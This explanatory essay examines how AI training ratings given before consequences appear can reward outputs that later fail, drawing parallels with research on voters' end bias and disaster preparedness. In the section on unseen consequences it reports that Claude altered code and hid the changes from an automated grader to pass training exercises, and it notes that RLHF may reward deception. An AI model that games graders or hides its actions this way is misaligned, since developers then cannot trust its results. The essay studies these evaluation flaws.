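# Evaluators who reward immediate appearances over delayed consequences in AI training

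## What goes wrong when an AI's action is scored before its results are in?

AI developers train their models partly on ratings. An evaluator, which may be a person or another model standing in for one, scores a model's output, and training makes highly scored behavior more common. The score often comes within minutes or hours, but the output's effects can take months to appear. Training can therefore favor outputs that look good when they are scored, even if they later turn out badly.

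Political scientists have for decades studied a related problem in retrospective voting, where people vote for or against those in office according to how things went under them. Healy and Malhotra (2013) review the research in *Retrospective Voting Reconsidered* and find that such voters sometimes, but not always, give governments effective incentives. Voters usually judge after some of the consequences have arrived, whereas a rater who compares two answers from a chatbot often judges before there have been any. When a president runs again, for example, voters have more than three years of growth and jobs figures to consider. Findings about voters therefore apply to only some of the ways in which scoring goes wrong in AI training.

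Suppose a company asks a coding agent (an AI model that edits software on its own) to fix slow page loads in its online shop. The agent writes a patch that saves a copy of each page for each visitor to disk, so that it loads immediately next time. The tests pass, a reviewer approves the patch, and the approval goes into the agent's training as a good score. But the patch never deletes the old copies, so three months later the disk fills up and the shop goes down.

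### How ratings become behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way to train on ratings, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

The developer first collects comparisons, in which the model answers the same prompt twice and an evaluator picks the better answer. Developers like comparisons because, as Lambert notes, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some evaluators also rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss. In the shop's case, the reviewer might pick patch A, which saves the copies, over patch B, which rewrites the slow database query but gains less speed and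 takes longer to read.

People can't rate every output that training requires, so the developer next trains a reward model, a second model that predicts evaluators' ratings. It gives each output a single number, $r$. The usual way to fit those numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modeling. It puts the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B at

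$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The probability is 50% if the two numbers are equal, about 73% if A's number is higher by one, and about 88% if A's number is higher by two. Training shifts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the evaluators' choices.

Then the developer trains the original model. It produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons themselves.)

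This loop doesn't check what happens to the shop's disk. The reviewer's choice raises the score for patch A and for patches that resemble it, so the agent writes more of them. A better reward model wouldn't help, since even a perfect one would only reproduce the reviewer's approval. A patch can also win a comparison without being sound, since one would win even if both filled the disk. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen.

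### Who scores, and when

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert, whose account runs into 2026. Anthropic engages such workers through data work platforms to choose between outputs, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. Contracts for this work can be short. In Lambert's example of a smaller one, worth about $500,000, the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. A rater who approved the shop's patch in the first week would have finished the job well before the disk filled.

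Users also score answers. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Depending on the product, these choices may be used to train the next model or only to compare existing ones. Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the data that may have gone into Claude Sonnet 5.5.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. A reaction arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours. At that pace, it could ship more than 400 versions between the approval of a bad patch and a failure three months later. One measure Cursor reports is whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase,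 which reflects slightly later results than a thumbs-up does. The shop's patch would also have scored well on that measure until the outage.

The remaining evaluators are AI judges, language models that score another model's output in place of a person. Lambert expects them to do a larger share of the rating, although nobody outside the leading companies knows the current balance between human and AI ratings. Teams new to RLHF often use AI judges because good human data is so expensive. An AI judge would score the patch at the same point as the human reviewer, so replacing the reviewer doesn't fix the timing problem. Automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program's tests, don't depend on anyone's impression, but they can also miss later problems, as with the shop's patch, which passed its tests.

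Scoring an output before its results are in causes problems when its value depends on what somebody later does with it, as with advice, plans and software. For much of what chatbots do, this isn't a problem. An evaluator can judge the quality of a short poem, for example, by reading it.

### Four faults that look alike

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this idea of value an exact form. A user talks with an AI until some moment $k$ and then acts on what it told them. The user's utility is the sum of how well things go at each later step, with distant steps usually counting for less:

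$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, u(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does, $u$ is how good that state and action are for the user, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $N$ is a horizon long enough for the results to appear. The sum is the true utility, which is how well an action served the user's aims once its consequences count. An immediate score is given at step $k$, when almost every term of the sum is still in the future.

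The most obvious problem is that the evaluator has to forecast consequences that haven't happened yet. When the reviewer approves the patch, the disk is still nearly empty. A careful reviewer might well predict that it will fill up, because the line that saves the copies is there to read. But Liang and colleagues worry that evaluators base their forecasts partly on the AI's own output, so training can reward a model for making good outcomes seem likely. For example, a note from the agent calling the patch safe at any level of traffic would probably raise its score, whether or not the note was true. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see real or simulated consequences before they rate the action.

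Evaluators can also go wrong when the consequences have arrived but they cannot see them. Suppose the shop goes down, the operations staff clear the disk, and nobody tells the person who rated the patch. Waiting longer would not have helped that rater. Evaluators can also lack facts that already exist when they score. Anthropic reports that Claude, during some of its training exercises, altered code and hid the changes from an automated grader in order to pass. When Anthropic took records of these sessions and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarize the work, without asking directly about the changes, the model mentioned them 96.2% of the time. An evaluator who had that summary would usually have known what the grader missed. Liang and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that RLHF could produce deceptive behavior when the feedback comes from users who can't fully observe an assistant's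 actions.

An evaluator who sees a log of the agent's work for the whole quarter, outage included, may still weigh it badly. One reason is end bias, which means giving the last part of a record more weight than it deserves. YouGov's *Why The Recent Economy Matters* (2012), by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, illustrates it with patients who judged a colonoscopy by how much it hurt at its peak and at its end, not by the overall experience. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that voters mean to judge presidents on growth over the full term but fall back on the election year because that figure comes to mind more easily. When the researchers supplied the full-term figure, the extra weight on the election year disappeared. A good summary may therefore be enough to correct end bias, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who scores the agent before the disk fills.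 End bias can help or hurt the agent, because an outage would count for too little if it came in the first week of the quarter and too much if it came in the last.

The evaluator can also get the cause wrong, and credit or blame the agent for luck. The disk might fill because another team switched on detailed logging, even though the agent's patch was fine. Or the patch might be bad, but the disk never fills because traffic fell. Scoring by what happened would punish the good patch and reward the bad one. An irrelevant shock is an event that affects the evaluator but carries no information about the quality of the agent or politician being judged. In *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews give droughts and global financial crises as examples of events that an incumbent (the person or party in office) can't control. They cite the political scientists Achen and Bartels, who think such events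 strongly affect voters' moods and therefore their votes. Hart and Matthews found little support for this view in their own experiments, though they did find a clear bias toward recent performance.

Avoiding one of these faults can make another more likely. A rater who waits three months to score the patch could blame it for an outage that another team caused, or weigh its long record unevenly. Scoring it on the first day would avoid both errors.

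### Where the voter evidence applies

Hart and Matthews divide the voter's task into two parts: combining a stream of information, such as quarterly jobs reports and crime news, into an impression of how things went, and deciding whether that impression is good or bad. In Moffett's summary, Healy and Malhotra divide it into observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation, which is the step from judgment to vote. Missing hidden consequences is a failure of observation, end bias is a failure of evaluation, and giving credit for luck is a failure of attribution. None of the steps corresponds to consequences that haven't happened yet, because voters who look back are judging past events. This framework doesn't fit every case, since some policies show results only after the election. Spending on disaster preparedness is probably the closest political parallel to the example of the reviewer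 and the patch.

We can learn little from research on end bias about a rater who compares two short answers, because that rater has no stretch of time to weigh wrongly. Other AI evaluators look more like voters. Lambert writes that in a long conversation, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete outcome. If that happens, end bias could become a larger problem for AI training than it is now, but elections differ from code review in so many other ways that someone would have to test this on raters.

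An evaluator with a long record must also decide how much of it to count. In an interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, Malhotra asked whether voters should judge a president on the current health of the economy, on the change over one year or over four, or against what the opponent would have achieved. Setting the horizon $N$ in the formula for true utility requires the same choice. The shop's patch is a success after two months but a disaster after three. Even with the outage, patch A may have been the better choice if slow pages under patch B would have driven away a third of the customers in the meantime.

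## Do voters reward what is recent and visible over what pays off later?

In US presidential elections, the economy in the election year seems to affect votes far more than the economy in the three years before it. Voters also reward a president's party for disaster relief, but not for spending that would have reduced the damage. A large part of the problem may be what voters get to see, rather than impatience. When researchers asked people, they generally said they cared about the whole term, and most preferred preventing disasters to paying for them afterwards.

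### The election-year economy

Healy and Lenz find a strong relationship between presidential election results and economic conditions in the election year, but hardly any for conditions in the first three years of the term. The incumbent party won by landslides in the boom years of 1964 and 1984 and lost heavily in the recession years of 1980 and 2008. Lenz, writing for YouGov, attributes most of the economy's influence to the last six months before the vote. Only about 20 presidential elections have taken place since the Second World War, so nobody can measure very precisely how much each period matters.

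Suppose incomes under President A grow by 4% a year for three years and then by 1% in the election year, while under President B they grow by 1% a year for three years and then by 4%. Incomes end up 13.6% higher under A and only 7.2% higher under B, but a voter who looks only at the election year would prefer B. In *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns*, Maclay (2014) mentions research suggesting that voters who weighed all four years would have elected a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000.

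Political scientists had two standard explanations for voters' focus on the election year. Voters might forget the earlier years, or they might deliberately give the election year extra weight because they think it is more informative. Healy and Lenz tested both ideas in more than two dozen national surveys and experiments between March 2010 and July 2012. When asked how they judged a president's economic record, people said they gave roughly equal weight to all four years, with a little extra for the recent ones. That counts against a deliberate focus on the election year, although people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately.

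In the experiments, participants looked at a graph of economic conditions in each year of an unnamed president's term, then rated the economy under that president. One graph showed Jimmy Carter's term and another showed Bill Clinton's first. Healy and Lenz report that participants consistently rated Clinton's economy much higher, even though total growth was higher under Carter and income was higher throughout his term. Across all the economies, ratings followed conditions in the fourth year. Neither forgetting nor party loyalty can explain this, because the graph included the early years and participants didn't know whose record it was.

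Showing participants the full-term total removed this end bias, even though they could have estimated the total from the yearly figures. So rather than ignoring the early years on principle, they had probably used an easier figure in place of the total, a habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls attribute substitution. The result also suggests that a complete record isn't enough to prevent end bias, since participants had the yearly figures and still needed to be shown the total.

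Lenz found a similar pattern in people's opinions of a president they did know. In a 2012 YouGov poll, he asked respondents to rate the economy since 2008 on a four-point scale, and then separately for 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days" on the same scale. A rating one point better for "these days" went with a rating 0.44 points better for the whole period, compared with 0.15 points for 2011. The correlation held when he controlled for party and approval of Obama, but Lenz warns that another variable could explain it and that some respondents may have taken "these days" to cover much of Obama's term.

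Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, attributes voters' focus on recent growth to the way governments and the media report the economy. They publish recent changes in jobs and incomes, but rarely the total for a president's term. People can't easily make up for the missing total from their own experience. *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of someone who spends $2,000 on something nice. An economist would count that as a gain, but the buyer has also lost a financial cushion. The post concludes that news coverage probably matters because it supplies hard numbers that people can compare from one election to the next.

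Healy and Lenz want agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics to publish cumulative figures along with the latest ones. Maclay quotes Lenz as saying that "getting bureaucracies to change is hard", but Lenz expects the media to follow if the agencies do. It's less clear whether voters would use the cumulative figures. People in the experiments studied a graph with no party label, but in a campaign, party loyalty and a lot of other news would also influence them.

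### Evidence that voters look further back

Some researchers doubt that voters are this short-sighted. Wlezien (2015) and Stiers, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2020) find that voters take in information from before the election year more continuously than is usually assumed.

Hellwig and Marinova (2016), in *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, similarly conclude that voters consider both the past year and the president's whole term, based on a survey of 1,044 Americans in March 2012. They chose the 2012 election because Obama's short-term and long-term economic records differed. The budget deficit, for example, had fallen over the past year but was much higher than in 2008. They randomly assigned about half the respondents to be asked how the economy had changed over the past year, and the others how it had changed since Obama took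 office. If voters cared only about recent conditions, answers about the past year should have predicted their votes better than answers about the whole term, but Hellwig and Marinova found no consistent difference.

Hellwig and Marinova's respondents didn't know the recent past especially well, either. Those asked about the whole term did better on unemployment than those asked about the past year (60% got the trend right, against 47%) but worse on economic growth (28% against 41%). The researchers call voters more misinformed than myopic.

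These results may conflict less with Healy and Lenz's than they seem to. Asking about Obama's whole time in office prompts people to consider all of it, which may work a little like showing them the total. In Lenz's poll, people's ratings of the whole term depended mostly on how they saw the current economy. People who vote on their opinion of the full term could therefore still be responding to recent conditions. The survey by Hellwig and Marinova can't rule this out, and it was conducted about eight months before a single election.

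The experiments are good evidence that people give too much weight to the end of a record when nobody gives them the total. How much this matters in a real election is less certain, and may depend on which figures voters saw.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Growth figures are public when people vote, but the benefits of a new levee may not show for years, and if it works, people see only an ordinary storm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether voters still reward spending on disaster preparedness.

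The researchers combined county-level data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The data covered the 3,141 counties and similar units of the United States, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report votes by county. Relief included payments to farmers for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or nearly $16 on relief for every $1 on preparedness.

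Their main model predicts the incumbent party's share of the presidential vote in county $c$ at election $t$:

$$V_{ct} = \alpha + \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}$$

$D$, $R$ and $P$ are disaster damage, relief and preparedness in the three years before the election. Each is the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person, so that a few counties with huge sums don't dominate. The term $\gamma_c$ accounts for constant features of a county, such as a long-standing Republican majority, and $\eta_t$ for anything that affected the whole country that year, such as a recession. $V_{c,t-1}$ is the party's previous share in the county, and $u$ is the remaining error. In effect, the model tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when it had received more money than usual.

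Voters rewarded relief spending. When the model also includes preparedness spending from the previous term, the estimate of $\beta_2$ is 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county would gain the party $0.454 \times (\ln 11 - \ln 2)$, or about 0.77 percentage points, there. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief.

The estimate for preparedness is −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of the 95% range is about 0.07, less than a sixth of the estimate for relief, so a reward for preparedness anywhere near the size of the one for relief is very unlikely.

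These are still correlations, because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the incumbent party received more of it, so Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote. The results hardly changed when they also controlled for income, race and total federal spending, or used a different statistical method.

Voters would have good reason to ignore preparedness if it didn't work, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated what it saves. A 1% increase in preparedness over two presidential terms, about $6.7 million, went with a 0.105% fall in damage in the following term, about $49.4 million. That comes to $7.37 saved per dollar within one four-year term. A levee lasts longer than that, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With interest at 4% a year and wear at 6%, the savings over all future terms add up to

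$$\frac{\$7.37}{1.04^4 \times 1.06^4 - 1} \approx \$15$$

The $15 figure is fairly rough, since the standard error on the 0.105% implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project might save less if governments already pick the most urgent ones. But even $3 would be a good return, and Healy and Malhotra's figure is close to the US Chamber of Commerce's $13, which appears in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*.

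### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra discuss five reasons why preparedness might earn no votes, and they were able to test some of them.

Voters may care more about private benefits than public ones. A farmer keeps the whole check for a ruined crop, while a levee protects everybody behind it and all taxpayers share the cost. To test this, Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments to individuals from collective spending such as debris removal. Direct relief payments won votes, with an estimate of about 0.52, but collective relief did not. Of the five explanations, this is the only one they found positive support for, and they call that support partial. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so they couldn't tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending if the money were paid to them directly.

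Another possibility is that voters don't notice preparedness, because its benefits are hard to see and journalists cover dramatic rescues more readily than drainage works. If this were the whole explanation, very large projects might be visible enough to win votes, but Healy and Malhotra found no size above which voters responded. However, they had no measure of media coverage, and people may not have heard of even a large project.

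Two other cases suggest that visibility does matter. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each under Project Impact, a program that brought local businesses and community leaders into disaster planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favorable to the party, which then held the presidency, in the counties with such projects than in others. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. Concern about flooding in New Orleans also rose and fell after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. (The two questions differ, so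 the true fall was probably smaller.)

Voters may also credit the wrong president for preparedness. A levee that one administration builds might not hold back a flood until another is in office. Healy and Malhotra separately examined projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, about 45% of preparedness spending, and found that these won no votes either. This makes it unlikely that voters were just confused about who had paid for a project. But a project finished in one term may not prevent any damage until the next, so the test doesn't fully rule out a timing problem.

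The fourth possibility is that voters can't see what would have happened otherwise. Someone who receives $5,000 in relief knows roughly how much worse off they would be without it, but someone whose street floods to the ankle can't easily tell that the water would have reached the windows without the new pumps. Healy and Malhotra don't test this explanation directly, but one of their results bears on it. Preparedness from the previous term didn't affect votes more in counties that then suffered heavy damage. So the incumbent party doesn't seem to have been rewarded even when a disaster put the earlier work to use, as one would expect if voters couldn't tell how much the work had helped. But voters might also never have heard of the work, or the party in power might have changed in the meantime.

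Finally, voters may be short-sighted. Healy and Malhotra compared relief spending in the year before the election with relief spending over three years and found that it won about as many votes either way. They conclude that voters weren't particularly short-sighted about disaster spending. But their test concerns end bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happened just before the election. Short-sightedness can also mean caring too little about future benefits. A voter could remember a flood-control project from three years ago and still not value it, because the flood hasn't come. Healy and Malhotra describe voters as myopic in this second sense, saying they "seem interested only in the cure".

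### What people choose when they know about prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that conclusion. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and inferred from them what voters wanted. If voters rarely hear about preparedness, a government might gain no votes from it even though nearly everyone would approve of it.

Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in the summer and fall of 2021, and another 2,104 in the fall of 2023 to see whether the Covid-19 pandemic had distorted the answers. Both groups were online-style quota samples rather than random ones, and the researchers weighted them to resemble the country. Respondents read that relief means spending after a disaster, that prevention means spending ahead of one, and that more spending might require higher taxes. Asked which the government should put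 first, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief, and 11% chose "other". Majorities put prevention first even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, and the 2023 survey gave similar results.

These answers might be shallow, since it is easy to agree with a proverb about prevention. Gilens and colleagues tested this in several ways. They asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned prevention or relief. Prevention came up in 30% of the answers and relief in 33%. Later they showed respondents nine reasons to favor prevention and ten to favor relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among people who had read both sets. For relief, the figures were 0.61 and 0.55. The opposing arguments weakened support for both positions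 by a similar amount, and prevention stayed well ahead.

They also asked respondents how likely they would be to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Each respondent considered governors who had and hadn't increased prevention spending, and governors who had and hadn't increased relief spending. The increases came with higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief spending.

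An earlier survey by Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness and 52% to relief. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness received about 6% of federal spending on the two. More than 60% of Bechtel and Mannino's respondents also supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain public opposition to preparedness, but Gilens and colleagues read the same figures as broad support. Their reading seems right on the budget question, since an even split would give preparedness a much larger share than it actually receives. The dam question is harder to interpret, because whether $14 million is a good price depends on how likely the flood is.

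Surveys can't show what people do when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found 12, of which 11 were questions that a legislature had put to voters at a general election. Voters approved nine of these 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such questions from 1990 to 2016. One fewer approval would have put the rate slightly below average. Some of the votes also followed a recent disaster. California's 2006 flood-protection measure, for instance, passed with 64% of the vote a year after Hurricane Katrina, and its supporters mentioned the hurricane in their argument on the ballot.

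The ballot measures are decent evidence that voters will pay for prevention when asked, but not that they reward politicians for it. Georgia Tech's account of the study conflates the two when it presents the referendums as showing that Americans vote for candidates who favor prevention, although the study's only candidates were hypothetical.

### Which explanations survive

Differences in what voters knew could explain both sets of results. Most voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties probably knew little about federal flood-control grants, while everyone in the survey by Gilens and colleagues had just read about the governor's spending. Gilens and colleagues think voters hear little about prevention for two reasons. The news media cover disasters more than the work that prevents them. Officials also underestimate how much voters care, as a study of state legislators by Anderson, DeLeo and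 Taylor (2022) found, so they may not publicize what they have done.

Collective relief fits this account less well. Crews clear debris where residents can see them, after a disaster everybody has heard about, yet Healy and Malhotra found that this work won no votes. Perhaps residents saw the clean streets but didn't know that the federal government had paid, whereas people who get a federal check usually know where it came from. Or perhaps voters reward only what they receive themselves, and are more public-spirited when they answer surveys. The existing studies can't settle this. Researchers would need to tell some voters in a real election about an incumbent's preparedness spending, leave others uninformed, and compare their votes.

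For now, a lack of information looks like the best-supported explanation, and a simple preference for cure over prevention looks weak. Heavy discounting of the future also looks weak, since respondents favored prevention even when it meant higher taxes now. A taste for private benefits remains possible. The other two explanations, that voters credit the wrong politician or struggle to work out how much damage was prevented, are harder to judge because neither problem could arise in the governor experiment. Respondents knew which governor had spent the money, and they judged the spending before any disaster had tested it.

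The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the coding agent from the online shop writes a new patch that saves copies of pages and also deletes old copies. A reviewer who would value the deletion but overlooks it needs only a note pointing to the right line. If the reviewer cares only about this week's page speed, the note won't change the score, and the developer needs a different reviewer or different instructions. A reviewer who looks back after three months without trouble can't tell whether the deletion kept the disk from filling up or traffic was too low to fill it anyway. That reviewer needs an estimate of how full the disk would have been without the deletion.

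## Do voters punish leaders for bad luck, and do these biases survive a controlled test?

Researchers have reported that American politicians lost votes because of shark attacks, droughts and football defeats. Later tests weakened all three findings without disproving them. Voters may also have good reason to react to some of these events, since a disaster can reveal how well a government prepared for it. The clearest evidence that luck distorts judgment comes from a game in which participants decided whether to keep or replace an agent that had been paying them. Participants also showed end bias, even though the game involved no party loyalty or news coverage.

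### The shark attacks of 1916

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in and around two coastal counties of New Jersey. President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November. In a 2002 paper and their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced Wilson's vote share by about 3 percentage points in the four counties of the Jersey Shore. They call this blind retrospection, meaning that people who suffer a loss punish whoever is in office, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

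Achen and Bartels (2018) are mostly concerned with economic loss. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, they report that resorts along the Shore were 75% vacant in the middle of their high season, and that people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem.

For their main estimate, they predicted Wilson's 1916 vote share in each county from his 1912 share, adjusting separately for the Shore counties and for the counties around Jersey City, where they believe party bosses and immigrant voters had turned against him. They left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had already fought Wilson in 1912, so 20 counties remained. By the usual calculation, a gap as large as the one they found on the Shore would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

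Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked for the same effect elsewhere. They matched all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States from 1872 to 2012 with county election results. An attack was associated with a loss of 0.5 points for the president's party in that county, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They ran ten versions of this test, including ones that counted only attacks in an election year or treated every coastal county in the state as affected. None gave an effect as large as one point, and each ruled out a loss of more than 2.2 points. One of the ten results was statistically significant, but ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time.

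Achen and Bartels reply that they never expected a typical shark attack to matter. They argue that voters had reason to connect the 1916 attacks with Wilson because a whole region lost income and people held the president responsible, and they suspect that hardly any of the other 96 attacks met those conditions. They also think Fowler and Hall measured the wrong thing. Any one irrelevant event may rarely sway an election, but there are so many that they could still decide a large share of elections. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it means that the shark evidence consists of one state in one election.

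### Is a 3-point gap unusual?

Fowler and Hall also reran the New Jersey comparison with different choices about which counties the attacks affected, which had strong party machines, and which to leave out. The estimate was not statistically significant in 74% of the 396 resulting versions, and it was less damaging to Wilson than the original in 91%.

Achen and Bartels object that many of these versions make no historical sense. One counts Hudson County as coastal, although its shoreline had docks and warehouses rather than beach resorts. Another uses a list of party machines from the 1960s. Achen and Bartels tried alternatives they considered plausible, such as adjusting for each county's share of immigrants, and found losses of 2.8 to 3.7 points, nearly all statistically significant. They have the stronger case, because even the six versions that Fowler and Hall set out in detail put the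 loss between 2.1 and 3.4 points. Wilson probably did do worse on the Shore than his 1912 vote would predict.

Even so, sharks may not have been the reason. Beach counties resemble each other, and something else might have moved their votes together that year. To see how often this happens, Fowler and Hall compared coastal with inland counties in 593 cases, each covering one state in one presidential election, with no fatal shark attack in that election cycle or the one before. They found a gap of at least 3.2 points, the size of the original estimate, in 32% of cases. The gap was statistically significant in 27% of cases, when chance alone should produce about 5%. They conclude that the right p-value (the probability of a gap this large if the attacks had no effect) is about .32, not .01.

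The usual calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the four Shore counties as independent evidence. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* explains that when votes in neighboring counties move together, the effective sample is smaller than the number of counties.

Achen and Bartels call these placebo tests a grab bag. They argue that everybody knows New York City votes differently from upstate New York, and that a critic who thinks something else changed the vote on the Jersey Shore in 1916 should say what it was. But we don't need to know what caused a gap to know that such gaps are common. Their complaint about the quality of the comparisons is stronger, because Fowler and Hall compared coastal counties of every kind without adjusting for party machines or anything else particular to the state, and cruder comparisons tend to produce bigger accidental gaps.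 The figure of .32 also counts gaps in both directions, and Achen and Bartels calculate that Fowler and Hall's results imply a significant loss on the shore about one time in seven. The true probability probably lies between .01 and .32, which is too uncertain to support a surprising claim about a single election.

### A borough with 90 voters

Achen and Bartels also compared beach towns with nearby towns in Ocean County. In Fowler and Hall's replication, Wilson's share fell 12.8 points more in four beach towns than in ten nearby ones. Much of the argument about this result concerns Seaside Park, a borough where 90 people voted in 1916. Achen and Bartels had left it out because they thought it had split in two since 1912. Fowler and Hall checked the boundary records, found no split, and put it back. The estimate then fell to 5.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

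Achen and Bartels went back to the archives and found that the handwritten returns for 1912 show no votes from Seaside Heights, the area next to Seaside Park. Until it became a separate borough in 1913, Seaside Heights legally belonged to a township whose only polling place was on the mainland, more than 11 miles away by two trains, and there was no road bridge until October 1914. Achen and Bartels infer that its residents had voted in Seaside Park instead. Consistent with this, when Seaside Heights, which was strongly Republican, held its own elections in 1913, the Democratic share in Seaside Park jumped by 10 points and the number of votes there fell.

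This is good detective work, and it probably justifies leaving the borough out. But adding one borough of 90 voters back in cuts the estimate for the whole county by more than half, so the estimate was never very reliable.

Fowler and Hall's comparison of 34 beach towns with 33 nearby towns across all four Shore counties is harder to dismiss. Wilson did 0.4 points better in the beach towns, with a standard error of 1 point, which makes a loss of 3 points there unlikely. Achen and Bartels decline to assess this result because they don't know how Fowler and Hall classified ambiguous towns such as Neptune Township, whose only oceanfront was a Methodist campground that banned alcohol. If Fowler and Hall put many towns in the wrong group, their estimate would be too close to zero.

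Wilson also gained votes in the two inland municipalities where a shark had swum up a river and attacked people. That counts against the idea that fear changed votes, but not against Achen and Bartels's argument about lost tourism. *Beaches or Boarding?* (*American Politics Research*, 2026) re-examines the attacks and the tourist trade. If lost income was the cause, Wilson's vote should have fallen most in towns that depended on summer visitors. Testing that would be more informative than comparing the coast with the interior.

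### Drought, football and a joint replication

Achen and Bartels have always presented the shark attacks as one vivid case, and they rely more on the weather. They studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and concluded that voters punish the party in power for them "most of the time", though the size of the punishment varied a lot. They found no punishment for locust plagues or the Spanish flu.

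Fowler and Hall object that Achen and Bartels criticize voters both for reacting to drought and shark attacks and for not reacting to locusts and flu, so almost any result could count as evidence of incompetence. Achen and Bartels reply that voters punish a leader only when someone has persuaded them that the leader is to blame, and nobody had done so for the locusts or the flu. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit any result if researchers decide whether voters blamed the president only after seeing the votes.

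College football avoids much of this argument because governments don't affect who wins. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Evaluations of Government Performance*, found that a win by the local college team in the ten days before an election gained the incumbent about 1.6 percentage points. They thought that a win puts people in a good mood, which makes them judge the incumbent more kindly. Fowler and Montagnes (2015) argued that the result was probably a coincidence, because the effect didn't vary as they would expect a real one to and professional football games had no effect.

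*A call for an open science approach to improve the transparency of observational research*, by Graham, Huber, Malhotra and colleagues, describes a later project that retested three of these findings together. The team included two researchers with a stake in the original results, Malhotra and Mo, and others without one. They collected the data again, added newer elections, and registered their analyses in advance so that nobody could choose a method after seeing its results.

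When Graham and colleagues added new elections to the data, the main results on drought and flood and on football held up. The drought result did not hold up when they compared each place with its own usual vote. It may reflect lasting differences between dry and wet places, although this comparison uses less of the data and can miss a real effect. A third finding, that tornadoes reduce incumbents' votes, depended on coding one variable differently from how the original article had described it. They could not confirm the original claims about which places or voters reacted most in any of the three cases. They conclude that the evidence is weaker than the original papers reported, but they don't dismiss it.

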